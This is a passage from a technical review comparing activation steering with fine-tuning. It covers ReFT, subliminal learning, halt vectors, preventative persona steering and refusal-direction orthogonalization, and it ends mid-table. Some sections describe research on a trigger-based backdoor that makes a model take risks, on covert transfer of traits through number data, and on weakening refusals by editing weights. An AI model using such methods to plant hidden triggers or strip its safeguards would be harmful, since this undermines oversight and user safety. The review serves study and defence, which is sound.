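| Language understanding (GLUE) | RoBERTa-large | 88.1 | 88.2 |

LoReFT achieved this with 15 to 65 times fewer trained parameters. It trained for longer than LoRA on the commonsense questions, but it still scored 79.5% on LLaMA-7B when the training length was matched. The arithmetic problems need a written solution, and Wu and colleagues suggest that an intervention on the prompt loses its effect as the answer gets longer.

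ReFT did less well in a later comparison, *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, which applied it at every layer of four newer models and tested them on six reasoning and reading benchmarks. On average, ReFT scored between 2.8 and 10.9 points below full fine-tuning, while LoRA ranged from 2.2 points below to 0.8 above. However, LoRA had about ten times as many parameters, and ReFT's inventors recommend applying it at every layer only for some tasks. On instruction-following, every-layer ReFT did slightly better than LoRA, but by less than the margin of error. ReFT therefore doesn't generally beat LoRA, as had been claimed, though it remains competitive on some tasks with a small fraction of the parameters.

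### Which weight changes steering can imitate

In a 2025 blog post, Adila and Cooper, in *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*, asked where a hook would have to act to copy what fine-tuning does to an MLP block. In most current language models this block computes

y = W_d m, with m = σ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h).

W_g and W_u are matrices that read the input h, σ is a nonlinear function, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and W_d writes the result. If fine-tuning changes the three matrices by small amounts δW_g, δW_u and δW_d, the output shifts by approximately

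(δW_d)m + W_d[(σ′(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h) ⊙ (δW_g h) + σ(W_g h) ⊙ (δW_u h)].

**Before the MLP.** Adding δh to the input produces the same bracket, with W_g δh in place of δW_g h and W_u δh in place of δW_u h. To copy the changes to the two reading matrices, a single δh has to match both terms. The shift has no term corresponding to (δW_d)m, the effect of changing the writing matrix. Suppose an MLP has one hidden unit with value 2 and outputs (2, 0), and fine-tuning changes W_d so that the output becomes (2, 1). Steering the input can change the first coordinate, but the second stays 0.

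A real MLP has more hidden units than outputs and can usually produce outputs in every direction, so the obstacle is weaker. For any one token, there may well be a δh that gives the right output. But a simple steering function has to produce a suitable δh for every token, which Adila and Cooper think is generally very hard, if not impossible.

A hook on the MLP's output acts after all the MLP's nonlinear steps, so it can match any change to the MLP's weights if the vector can be chosen freely. In the small example, it adds (0, 1). However, the block's full output is the sum of the MLP's output and the stream that bypasses the MLP, and that stream carries the effects of fine-tuning on attention. Adila and Cooper write that steering after the MLP covers at most about 70% of the block output that fine-tuning changes, and only about 40% in some layers.

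The finished paper, *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, which they wrote with three colleagues, shows where these numbers come from. In a Llama model answering pronoun puzzles, the MLP's output was 40 to 70% as long as the block's whole output, depending on the layer. This measures the size of the output, not how much fine-tuning changed it, and fine-tuning could change a short vector more than a long one. The percentages also aren't shares of a whole, because the lengths of vectors don't simply add. For example, (3, 0) and (0, 4) add up to a vector of length 5, and their own lengths are 60% and 80% of that, which totals 140%. The range suggests that the bypass matters, but it doesn't measure how much of fine-tuning's effect steering would miss.

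**After the whole block.** Adding a vector to the MLP's output just before it joins the stream gives the same sum as adding it to the stream just afterwards. The two sites therefore work equally well if any vector can be chosen for any token. They differ when a steering function computes the vector, because a function placed after the MLP depends only on the MLP's output, while one placed after the block depends on the whole stream. In the extreme case where W_d is zero, the function after the MLP receives zero for every token and can only return a constant.

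The later site has a drawback. Once the MLP's output has been added to the residual stream, a linear function can separate the two only if they occupy separate directions. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* proves that the smallest possible error in copying one kind of linear steering with the other depends on how much the two sets of activations overlap in their structure across examples.

In each of the four models, trained low-rank hooks after every block came within 0.9 points of full fine-tuning on average while training at most 0.04% as many parameters. The reason is less clear. Adila and Cooper attributed their advantage over ReFT to placing the hook after the block instead of after the MLP, but Wu and colleagues' ReFT code already hooks the block's output. The finished paper describes ReFT correctly and acknowledges that its experiments don't fully separate the effect of hook placement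 from that of steering every layer. Its hook also drops ReFT's orthogonality constraint.

Even a single constant vector per layer came within 1.7 to 4.7 points of full fine-tuning on average. But on one task, nested list operations, it fell 11.8 points short in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3. This version uses the fewest resources and, when applied at every token, is also the easiest to make permanent, as a bias.

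### What neither can do alone

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* also shows that steering and weight changes have different limitations. Suppose a block turns a number x into x + max(0, x), where the first x bypasses the MLP and max(0, x) is the MLP's output. This block doubles positive numbers and leaves negative ones unchanged. The desired block triples positive numbers and doubles negative ones.

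The desired block, 2x + max(0, x), multiplies negative numbers by 2 and positive numbers by 3. Neither change alone can produce it. Changing the MLP's output weight gives x + α·max(0, x), which leaves negative numbers unchanged. Scaling the block's output gives β(x + max(0, x)), which always multiplies positive numbers by twice as much as negative ones. Using both changes, with α = 0.5 and β = 2, gives the desired block. The proof holds the MLP's internal features fixed, so fine-tuning could do more if it also changed the MLP's reading matrices. A model with many dimensions may also separate the two terms in other ways.

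Training a LoRA and a hook together gave little benefit at first, because both learned nearly the same directions. Forcing their outputs to be at right angles helped on some tasks. On grade-school maths, the combination reached 24.4% in Gemma 3 1B, compared with 23.8% for a larger LoRA and 23.4% for full fine-tuning. On the pronoun puzzles, it reached 59.3% in Llama 3.2 1B, compared with 64.3% for the larger LoRA alone.

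### When a weight change acts like a steering vector

Training can also produce weights that behave as if a hook were installed. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found this while studying how a model applies what it learned in fine-tuning to very different questions. In one task, they trained Gemma 3 12B on distances and directions between cities and a place called "City 12345", then tested whether it could name the place. In other tasks, the model had to describe a function after seeing only inputs and outputs, or recognize that it took risks after learning to pick risky options.

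One experiment trained a rank-64 LoRA, which can add vectors in 64 independent directions, on one MLP matrix in one layer. The vectors the LoRA added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar nearly all lay along the same line, though they could differ in size and sign.

Wang and colleagues then replaced the LoRA with a fixed vector along that line. On a function task this matched the LoRA in early layers, but overall the results varied more and generalized less well. This may be partly because a fixed vector, unlike the LoRA, can't add more at one token than at another. Vectors trained from scratch did better, matching or beating LoRA on the city, function and risk tasks. But they were added only at the codename or just before the answer, so they would still need a hook. Training again from a different random start also gave quite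 different vectors, so a vector that works isn't necessarily the only direction for a concept.

A fourth task trained the model to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. A vector added to the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger, learned this rule almost perfectly. The vector probably changes the last token's attention queries so that they match something only when the trigger is present. Restoring the original queries stopped the trigger from working. Neither the vector nor LoRA made the model report that it had a trigger, which was the test of generalization, so the task gives no evidence about whether a vector can match LoRA where LoRA succeeds.

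### Computing the vector from the weights

Instead of looking for a constant shift in a LoRA's outputs, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, compute one with calculus. Multiply a LoRA's weight change ΔW by a strength s, so that the model's weights are W + sΔW. At s = 0 this is the original model, and at s = 1 the fine-tuned one. For an input x, the activation at some layer is then approximately

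h(x, s) ≈ h(x, 0) + s · ∂h/∂s, with the derivative taken at s = 0.

The derivative is a vector in activation space, so it can serve as a steering vector. It differs from input to input, so Kunda and colleagues average it over a set of examples to get a single vector.

The approximation assumes that the activation changes in a straight line as s grows, but nonlinear steps and changes to several layers make its path curve. For one LoRA, the error is at most about ½Cs², where C bounds the curvature along the path, summed over the activation's coordinates. For example, if one coordinate follows 3 + 2s + 0.5s², the approximation predicts 5 at s = 1, but the true value is 5.5. At s = 2, the error is four times as large. A LoRA that makes a strong change is therefore poorly suited to this conversion unless the path is nearly straight.

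Averaging also discards whatever the LoRA does differently for different inputs. If the derivative is 2 for one prompt and 4 for another, the vector uses 3, which is wrong for both. Kunda and colleagues bound the mean squared error from this step by L²Q²/2, where L is the largest distance between two inputs in the set and Q is the fastest rate at which the derivative changes with the input. This bound limits the error in activations but doesn't measure how much of a behaviour the vector will miss.

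Kunda and colleagues convert LoRAs to vectors so that behaviours can be combined by adding the vectors together. They report better control than existing steering methods, for both single and combined behaviours. They also developed HeRD-Merging, a way of merging LoRAs that adds trained corrections to reduce the curvature, and report that it makes the resulting vectors more accurate.

### Reinforcement learning in image generators

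The broadest evidence comes from outside language models. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) studied image and video generators, which turn random noise into a picture over many steps. Reinforcement learning (RL) makes these models better at tasks such as writing requested words in an image or placing the right objects together. Both tasks depend heavily on the prompt, so one would expect the weight change from RL to have a different effect for each prompt.

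Meral and colleagues froze the original models and added fixed vectors to the output of every block. The vectors differ between blocks, between image and text tokens, between early and late steps, and between runs with and without the prompt, but they are the same for every prompt and every token of a given type. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium needs 288,768 numbers for these vectors, compared with 18.8 million for the LoRA. The researchers fitted the vectors to copy the RL-trained model's predictions at each step, without using the reward. They also tried the standard steering method of taking the average difference in activations between the two models.

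| Original model | What RL rewarded | Gain recovered by average difference | Gain recovered by fitted vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Human preference (PickScore) | 61.0% | 90.8% |
| Same, without a penalty for drifting from the original | Human preference (PickScore) | 70.8% | 95.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Legible requested text | 21.5% | 94.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Correct objects and composition | 12.2% | 95.9% |
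| FLUX.1-dev | Human preference (PickScore) | 64.7% | 90.0% |
| FLUX.1-dev | Human preference (HPSv2.1) | 79.0% | 96.3% |
| Wan2.1 (video) | Human preference and video quality | 59.3% | 111.9% |
| VBVR-Pro (video) | Rule-based score | 60.8% | 89.8% |

In the image models, the fitted vectors recovered 90 to 96% of the reward gain. The average difference recovered far less, especially for text and composition, so someone who saw only the averaging results would have concluded that RL's change was mostly not a constant shift. For legible text, the part of the fitted vectors at right angles to the average difference kept 96% of their gain on its own. The average change in activations can therefore be a poor guide to the change that improved the output.

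A constant vector can help different prompts in different ways because the frozen model determines how it affects each one. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the vector affects the picture mainly through image tokens' attention to text tokens. When Meral and colleagues made the image tokens attend to the original model's text representations instead, most of the text and preference gains disappeared. The same change removed most of the RL-trained models' gains, which suggests that vectors and weight changes work by the same route.

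Steering vectors can recover the reward gained through RL without reproducing the RL-trained model. On Wan2.1, they earned 111.9% of the gain, so they must have changed the videos differently from RL. The two video models were the only ones of six candidates in which RL had clearly raised the reward. The vectors can also be trained without an RL-trained model to copy. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, training them from zero directly on the reward gave 104.6% of the original gain for text and 103.6% for preference. Meral and colleagues cite similar findings in language models by Sinii and colleagues, who used RL to train steering vectors to solve maths problems and matched or nearly matched full RL fine-tuning.

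## Training steered behaviour into the weights

When a steering hook can't be folded exactly into the weights, an engineer can still train the weights to approximate its effect. The result depends on whether the training copies the steered model's text, its token probabilities or its activations. Another procedure keeps the hook on while the model learns from ordinary examples and then removes it, usually to keep a trait out of the weights.

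In the table, π₀ is the original model, π_θ is the model being trained, and a plus sign means the hook is on. x is the prompt, y is the answer, h is an activation in π_θ, and h* is the activation that steering would produce.

| Procedure | Loss to minimize | Where the hook runs during training |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation from sampled text | −log π_θ(y given x), where π₀⁺ wrote y | In a frozen teacher |
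| Distillation from probabilities | The gap between the next-token probabilities of π₀⁺ and π_θ | In a frozen teacher |
| Activation matching | ‖h − h*‖² | Nowhere, because the vector only serves to compute h* |
| Preventative steering and concept ablation | −log π_θ⁺(y given x), where y comes from a dataset | In the model being trained |

### Learning a vector from number sequences

The most detailed evidence on sampled text comes from subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered. One copy of a model is told to love owls and writes lists of numbers. A second copy, trained on those lists, comes to prefer owls too. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the second copy mainly learns a steering vector.

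In their main experiment, they told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, that it loved cats. They collected 10,000 of its number sequences after dropping any that hinted at cats, such as a play on nine lives. They then trained a rank-8 LoRA on these sequences with the ordinary next-token loss,

L = −(1/|y|) Σ_t log π_θ(y_t | x, y₁…y_{t−1}),

where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. Over six training runs, the student named the cat as its favourite animal in 67.7% of answers on average, compared with 2.0% for the original model.

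The instruction shifts the teacher's average activations by one vector, and training on the numbers shifts the student's by another that points in a similar direction. In a student trained on ordinary number lists, the shift has a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the teacher's vector. When Blank and colleagues used a hook to remove the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote the numbers, the student picked up almost no preference for cats. When they reset the component of the trained student's activations along its own vector to the original model's value, more than half of the cat-related behaviour disappeared, but not all of it.

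They then replaced the instruction with a hook that added a vector to every prompt token at one layer. Some vectors stood for happiness, pirate speech, Shakespearean language, nature, conciseness, baby talk or Gen-Z slang, and others were random. The student again trained only on numbers. For every vector, including the random ones, its cosine similarity with the student's shift rose above 0.5 within 1,000 training steps.

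In this experiment, the students' answers to ordinary questions changed only when the vector also had a clear effect on the teacher at run time. The vectors for baby talk and slang affected fewer than 20% of the teacher's answers. The students' weights still learned these vectors, but the students did not pick up the traits.

A student can learn a pirate vector from numbers because adding a vector to the residual stream slightly changes the probability of every next token, including digits. Adding the cat vector at one token position lowered the original model's loss on the cat lover's numbers from 0.727 to 0.682 per token, about a third of the reduction from the full instruction. A student that learns the vector therefore predicts the numbers better.

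These effects on digits are specific to one model. When Blank and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of four other sizes on the same cat numbers, the models' preference for cats changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points.

The signal is also weak, because the gradient, which the optimizer uses to update the weights, has only a small component along the vector. In plain gradient descent, a few LoRA parameters with very large gradients outweigh this component. Adam, a more common optimizer, rescales the update to each parameter, so the small component can build up. Nief and colleagues report that plain gradient descent can also work with careful tuning, but Blank and colleagues couldn't reproduce this.

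Training all the weights instead of a LoRA gave weaker and less consistent results. Students of teachers steered with a hook still moved towards the steering vector, with cosine similarities above 0.3, but in the animal experiment full fine-tuning didn't strengthen the preference in any of three models. Plain gradient descent reached a similar training loss to Adam without passing on the trait, so an engineer who distils a steered model through its text should test the behaviour directly rather than rely on a low loss.

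### Learning from a steered teacher's probabilities

*Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* uses a teacher's probabilities to improve reasoning. These cover the whole vocabulary at each position, whereas sampled text shows only one token. The steering vector is the difference between the model's average activations on two groups of its own solutions to maths problems. The first group contains solutions that reached a correct answer within a token budget, and the second contains all the others, including correct solutions that exceeded the budget.

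During training, the student writes a solution with no hook. A frozen copy of the original model then reads the same text with the hook on. At each position, the student's probabilities p_S move towards the steered teacher's, p_T. The loss is

L = (1/|y|) Σ_t Σ_v min( p_T(v) log[p_T(v)/p_S(v)], τ ),

where v runs over the vocabulary and τ = 0.06 is a cap. Without the cap, the inner sum would be the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

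Suppose the teacher gives "Therefore" a probability of 0.8 and the student gives it 0.5. This entry would add 0.8 × ln 1.6, or about 0.38, to the loss, but the cap reduces it to 0.06. A small change in the student's probability leaves the capped value at 0.06, so the entry no longer trains the student to match the teacher. The cap thus limits how closely the student can follow the teacher's largest changes.

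The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics competitions, in percent.

| Model | Original | Hook on throughout each solution | Distilled, no hook |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 67.6 | 25.6 | 71.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 40.4 | 13.8 | 44.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 64.1 | 62.2 | 66.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.3 | 62.1 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.3 | 62.4 | 65.3 |

In the two DeepSeek models, the hook ruined performance when it ran while the model wrote whole solutions, but training students on the hooked model's probabilities improved their performance, so the students didn't learn to behave like the steered model. One likely reason is that the teacher only scores text that the unsteered student wrote, so the teacher's mistakes can't build up from one token to the next. The cap may be another reason, but no experiment separates the two. The same hook could also help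 when it started later. In the first model, starting it partway through attempts that had failed or overrun the budget raised the share that ended in a correct answer from 26.6% to 66.0%.

Each competition has only 30 problems, and the distilled scores come from selected checkpoints, so gains of two to five points are encouraging but imprecise. In a separate programming test, the first model's success rate rose from 49.6% to 51.0% with one attempt and from 65.7% to 70.9% with twelve attempts.

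It is harder to tell whether these students learned the vector. Training with a random, shuffled or reversed vector made accuracy fall over time, so the vector's direction matters. But these tests measured the students' answers and did not check whether their activations had moved along the vector.

The vector also mixes correctness with speed. A vector built by contrasting short correct solutions with long correct ones still improved the student. A vector built by contrasting correct and incorrect solutions of similar length raised accuracy at first, then lowered it below its starting point. So part of what *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* trains into the weights may be a tendency to reach an answer within the budget.

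### Matching one number or the whole activation

A model trained with a loss on outputs can learn to produce the same words as the steered model through any internal change, while a loss on activations also specifies where in the network the change should appear.

An early example is LoRRA (low-rank representation adaptation), from *Representation Engineering* by Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023). It trains a LoRA to bring a model's activations close to the original activations plus a steering vector. Ackerman's *Representation Tuning* (2024) instead maximizes the cosine similarity between the activations and the vector, so the term to minimize is −cos(h, v). (Contrastive weight steering, which finds a behaviour's direction among the weights themselves, needs no activation target.)

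Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026) found in *The Halt Vector* that training towards a single number, such as cosine similarity, can fail badly. This can happen because different activations can give the same number. In the brevity example, the direction is r = (0.6, 0.8), and adding 5r moves the activation (2, 1) to (5, 5), whose component along r is 7. If the loss only requires a component of 7, (9, 2) meets the requirement as well as (5, 5), because 0.6 × 9 + 0.8 × 2 = 7.

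The activation (9, 2) has also moved at right angles to r, in a direction that may carry unrelated information that later layers need. Using the squared distance from (5, 5) as the loss penalises this unwanted movement, because the loss is 0 for the first activation and 25 for the second.

### The Halt Vector

Jayabahu and Adeleke wanted a reasoning model to stop thinking once it had the answer. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes a long chain of thought before it replies and often continues well after it could have answered correctly. In their development set, the extra reasoning changed a correct answer to a wrong one on 21.0% of problems and corrected a wrong answer on only 5.1%.

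The researchers cut the model's reasoning off at various points and made it answer immediately, to measure when it could have answered correctly. The forced-answer point is the earliest point that gives a correct answer, and any reasoning after it may be unnecessary.

The halt vector is the average activation after a boundary in the chain of thought minus the average activation before it. The boundary is the point where the model's probability for the first token of the correct answer reaches 0.9 and stays there. Both averages come from the same chains of thought, so problem difficulty is the same on both sides.

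As a runtime hook, the vector controlled length well but reduced accuracy. At layer 18 of 28, a modest strength shortened the reasoning by 31% and cut accuracy from 72% to about 56%. Jayabahu and Adeleke accepted this because they needed the vector only to make the model stop, and if it acts after the forced-answer point, the answer should already be correct.

They then trained a LoRA on the layers up to 18 and froze the later ones so that they would keep responding to the vector as before. The first loss rewarded a larger projection onto the halt vector. The strongest version made the reasoning 43% longer on the 24 training problems and cut accuracy from 81% to 57%. It also raised the share of unfinished chains of thought from 5% before training to 39%.

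What worked was matching the whole activation. For the token at position t, the target is

h*(t) = h₀(t) + s(t) a û,

where h₀(t) is the original model's activation, û is the halt vector scaled to length 1, and a is the size of the steering step. The schedule s(t) reaches its full value at the forced-answer point and stays there. The loss is

L = L_LM + λ · (1/|T|) Σ_{t∈T} ‖h(t) − h*(t)‖² / a²,

where T is the set of tokens in the chain of thought, λ is a weight (set to 1), and L_LM is the ordinary next-token loss on the full reasoning trace.

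After 12 passes over the 24 training problems, the model thought for 25% fewer tokens on them, at 79% accuracy. It also thought less on problems outside the training set:

| Test set | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Thinking tokens before | Thinking tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 held-out problems of the training type | 84.5% | 83.5% | 6,617 | 5,014 |
| AMC competition | 81.3% | 82.2% | 6,280 | 4,760 |
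| AIME 2024 competition | 51.2% | 49.2% | 10,413 | 7,898 |
| AIME 2025 competition | 35.8% | 38.5% | 10,808 | 8,376 |
| MATH500 | 93.4% | 93.0% | 3,101 | 2,495 |

These are cuts of 20 to 24%. Jayabahu and Adeleke describe accuracy as maintained because it changed by about as much as it varies between training runs with different random seeds, roughly 2 points. Their sampling error is about 4 points, so a small real loss could go unnoticed. The share of chains of thought that ran to the token limit without ending also fell, from 31% to 6% on one AIME set and from 38% to 9% on the other.

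To test whether the direction mattered, they repeated the training with two other vectors of the same length. One, a "value axis" that another team had linked to confidence and verbosity in a different model, shortened thinking by only 4% on the training problems and 2% on AMC. The other, a random vector, lengthened thinking by 10% on the training problems and 3% on AMC. The timing of the target therefore can't explain the effect by itself.

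The trained model shortens its reasoning more on some problems than on others. Across 100 held-out problems, the size of the cut correlated at 0.70 with the share of the original reasoning that came after the forced-answer point. The 95% confidence interval is wide (0.25 to 0.85) but excludes zero. During training, the schedule set the stopping point using the correct answers. The trained model has no access to these answers, so it must have learned some signal of when to stop as well as how.

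The weight changes did not reproduce the steering exactly. Across all thinking tokens, the median movement along the halt vector was only about 8% of the full steering step, while the median drift at right angles to the vector was about 30%. The 8% is low partly because the median includes tokens before the forced-answer point, which have a smaller target. Still, the model seems to have learned a stopping behaviour that needs only a small shift along the vector.

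The failed versions drifted at least 5.2 units for each unit of movement along the vector, compared with at most 3.7 for the versions that matched the whole activation. More drift also went with lower accuracy. These results are consistent with drift causing the failure, but they don't prove it. When Jayabahu and Adeleke added a penalty for drift to the single-number loss, the penalty also suppressed nearly all movement along the vector, so the test couldn't show whether drift was the cause.

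### Why longer training eroded the halt

Training on more problems for longer nearly erased the effect. The cut on held-out problems was 24% after 12 passes over 24 problems. With 150 problems, it was 19% after 4 passes and 0.2% after 12.

Jayabahu and Adeleke attribute this to a conflict between the two parts of the loss. The activation term trains the model towards stopping after the forced-answer point, while L_LM trains it to reproduce the whole original trace, including the long stretch after that point. As training goes on, the effect of L_LM outweighs that of the activation term.

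An experiment with shortened traces supports this explanation. Training on traces cut off at the forced-answer point, for 12 passes over 150 problems, reduced thinking by 23.1%, but accuracy on the held-out problems fell from 84.5% to 73.3%. A safer way to use more data was to train separate LoRAs on 24 problems each and average their weights. Averaging six LoRAs, which together covered 144 problems, reduced thinking by 24.9% with about the same accuracy as a single LoRA.

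Jayabahu and Adeleke tested a single model, on mathematics only, and their accuracy scores depend on the grading software. The method needs problems with known answers, because otherwise there is no forced-answer point to train on. They don't claim a better trade-off between length and accuracy than reinforcement learning with a well-tuned length penalty, or than a hook that ends the reasoning when the model seems confident. Their version of such a hook cut thinking on AMC by 40% but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points. They do claim that the trained model has the advantage of needing no extra code at run time and no reinforcement learning.

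### Leaving the hook on during training

Developers sometimes have to fine-tune on data that contain a trait they don't want. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced persona vectors, which are steering vectors for such character traits, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up). The method needs only a plain-language description of the trait to build the usual difference-of-means vector.

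Subtracting a persona vector at run time weakens the trait. Preventative steering instead adds the vector while the model is being fine-tuned, then removes the hook for good. The loss is the usual one on the dataset's answers, computed with the hook on:

L = −(1/|y|) Σ_t log π_θ⁺(y_t | x, y₁…y_{t−1}), where the hook replaces h with h + cv.

Using a hook to add sycophancy during training can make a model less sycophantic. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that, with the hook in place, the model does not need to shift along the sycophancy direction to fit the data.

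Suppose the weights produce a component b along the trait's direction, b starts at 1, and the training data fit best when the total component is 4. Without a hook, the loss is (b − 4)², and training raises b to 4. With a hook that adds 3, the loss is (b + 3 − 4)², which is already zero at b = 1, so training leaves b unchanged and the component is still 1 after the hook is removed. With a hook that adds only 2, training raises b to 2. With a hook that adds 5, training lowers b to −1.

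Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, tested a similar idea, using a frozen LoRA instead of a vector to supply the unwanted trait. Attaching the LoRA lowered the loss at the start of training, as expected if it already accounted for part of the data. A random LoRA of the same size gave no protection, so merely disturbing the training isn't enough.

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), from Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), also uses a hook only during training, but the hook removes a concept instead of supplying it. The loss is the same next-token loss, with a hook that extends directional ablation to several directions at right angles to each other, the columns of a matrix U:

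h′ = h − UUᵀh.

The gradient undergoes the same projection as it passes back through the hook, so it can't train the weights to write more along those directions. In the small calculation, the model's output no longer depends on b, so the gradient doesn't move b away from 1.

However, the data still contain the trait, so the model can lower its loss by learning to produce it through other directions. With preventative steering, learning the trait lowers the loss by less, because the hook already supplies it.

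### How much of the trait stays out

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on data displaying sycophancy or hallucination. Without steering, this raised the trait scores from 4–34% to 89–100%. The table shows the trait scores after preventative steering at the highest strength they tried, c = 3. It also shows the range of scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, across both traits and all strengths from 0 to 3.

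| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% | 69.6–70.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% | 58.0–62.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% | 74.7–76.2% |

Changing the steering strength never shifted the MMLU score by more than 2.1 points for a given model and trait. This agrees with Chen and Arditi's *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (2025), which recommended the method because it preserves MMLU scores. But the method only partly suppressed the traits, and it reduced hallucination in Llama only slightly. The small calculation assumed that one direction represents the whole trait and that the hook has the right strength, and either assumption could be false in a real model.

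Subtracting the same vectors at run time brought trait scores below 6% while coherence stayed above 89%, except for hallucination in Llama, where coherence fell to 40%. Tang and colleagues applied runtime steering to the original models, which had much less of the trait to remove than the fine-tuned ones, so these scores don't show that runtime steering works better. They measured MMLU only for preventative steering, so their results can't show which method preserves more general knowledge for the same effect.

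Preventative steering also changed more than the chosen trait. In Qwen2.5-7B, the hallucination vector left the trait at 77.3%, but compliance with harmful requests on HarmBench fell from 72.3% to 4.4%. Training on the hallucination data seems to have weakened refusal, so the vector may mostly have kept that side effect out of the weights. Each figure comes from a single training run.

Riché and colleagues compared preventative steering with CAFT in nine setups, each with training data that contained one wanted and one unwanted trait. In one setup, the model was supposed to learn to answer in French, but the French answers in its training data also recommended dangerous extreme sports. Training on such advice can make a model behave badly on unrelated topics too. On average, preventative steering was better than CAFT at balancing keeping the wanted trait against suppressing the unwanted one,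 but results varied a lot between setups and the error ranges were wide.

A model that scores low on a trait after the steering hook is removed may still have learned the trait, but produce it only under the conditions of training. This happens with inoculation prompting, which asks for the unwanted trait in the training prompts and leaves the request out afterwards. Riché and colleagues found that the trait could return when a prompt negated the training instruction or shared its keywords.

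In their experiments with frozen LoRAs, training with a LoRA for an unrelated trait reduced both the wanted and the unwanted trait after they detached it. This suggests that the model had tied some of what it learned to the LoRA's presence. A model trained with a steering vector could come to depend on the vector in the same way.

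## What each form costs in capability and side effects

A runtime hook and a weight edit that exactly reproduces it compute the same function, so they do the same damage to a model's other abilities. If ablating a direction at every layer lowers a model's score on a maths test by one point, orthogonalizing its weights against that direction also lowers it by one point, apart from rounding error. When two methods do different amounts of damage, the difference must therefore come from which parts of the network they affect, at which tokens, how strongly and along which direction, not from where the change is stored. Most published comparisons vary several of these factors at once.

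### Matching the effect before comparing the cost

A method may appear to have few side effects only because it does very little. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports an example for a weight edit and another for a hook. AlphaEdit, a method for changing single facts in the weights, restricts its edits to avoid disturbing ordinary prompts. When Sun and colleagues used it to make Llama-2-7B-Chat refuse more harmful requests under attack, refusals rose only from 49.9% to 50.3%, and accuracy on ordinary tasks fell only from 35.5% to 35.0%. Activation-Steered Compression, a hook for shortening reasoning, sets its own strength to keep output probabilities nearly unchanged. In Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a reasoning model, solutions to MATH-500 problems averaged 6,715 tokens with the hook and 6,675 without it. Neither result helps to decide whether weight edits or hooks have fewer side effects.

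A fair test tries several strengths for each method, because the strength multiplies vectors of different lengths and the same value isn't equivalent across methods. At each strength, the experimenter records both the target behaviour and some measure of general ability. They can then compare the loss of general ability at strengths that change the behaviour equally, or the change in behaviour at strengths that reduce general ability equally.

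Sun and colleagues did the latter. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images and text, their best hook raised refusals under attack from 73.9% to 85.4% and lowered average accuracy on ordinary tasks from 76.6% to 76.0%. One of their weight edits also left accuracy at 76.0%, but raised refusals to 98.2%. None of the four hook strengths raised refusals above 85.4%, so matching the effect would have been impossible. Stronger steering reduced both refusals and accuracy.

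Two methods with the same average effect can still differ on individual prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes how a vector that works on average can have no effect on some prompts and the opposite of the intended effect on others. If one method shortens every answer by 20 tokens, and another shortens half of them by 60 and lengthens the rest by 20, both shorten answers by 20 tokens on average, but a user would notice the difference.

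### What a multiple-choice test can miss

In a typical multiple-choice test, the model processes the question once, and the experimenter compares the probabilities of the answer letters at the last token. If a hook adds the steering vector only at that token, at layer 15, everything the model computed at earlier tokens stays intact. The vector can do harm only through its effect on the layers above 15 at that one token.

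In a long answer, each new token is in the last position when the model processes it, so the hook acts on every one. Later tokens also attend to the steered activations, and any mistake the model writes becomes part of its input. If each steered token had a 0.2% chance of making the answer go wrong, a single-pass test would show a 0.2% loss, but about 86% of 1,000-token answers would go wrong.

A weight edit acts on every token, including those in the question, so a single-pass test detects more of its damage than of the damage from a last-token hook. The hook could therefore score better on such a test and still do just as much harm in long answers. MMLU, on which preventative steering kept scores within about two points, is a single-pass test. A better comparison applies both changes at the same tokens and has the model write out its answers.

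Losses are sometimes larger on long outputs. For example, the hook from the self-distillation experiments ruined two DeepSeek models' maths scores when it ran throughout each solution. Sun and colleagues found a similar loss in Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which refines a whole draft over many steps instead of writing one token after another. Their hook, which ran at all 16 steps, reduced average accuracy from 33.8% to 4.6% at a strength of 0.18 and to 0.1% at 0.22. Their weight edit, which also acts at every step, left average accuracy at 18.8%, but maths accuracy fell from 15.2% to 0.6%. Both figures come from a single run.

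### Benchmark scores after orthogonalization

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues measured how much general ability chat models lose when their weights are orthogonalized, meaning edited so that they no longer write along the refusal direction. They compared each edited model with the original on MMLU, ARC (school science questions), GSM8K (grade-school maths problems) and TruthfulQA. The table gives the change in percentage points for the largest model in each family.

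| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
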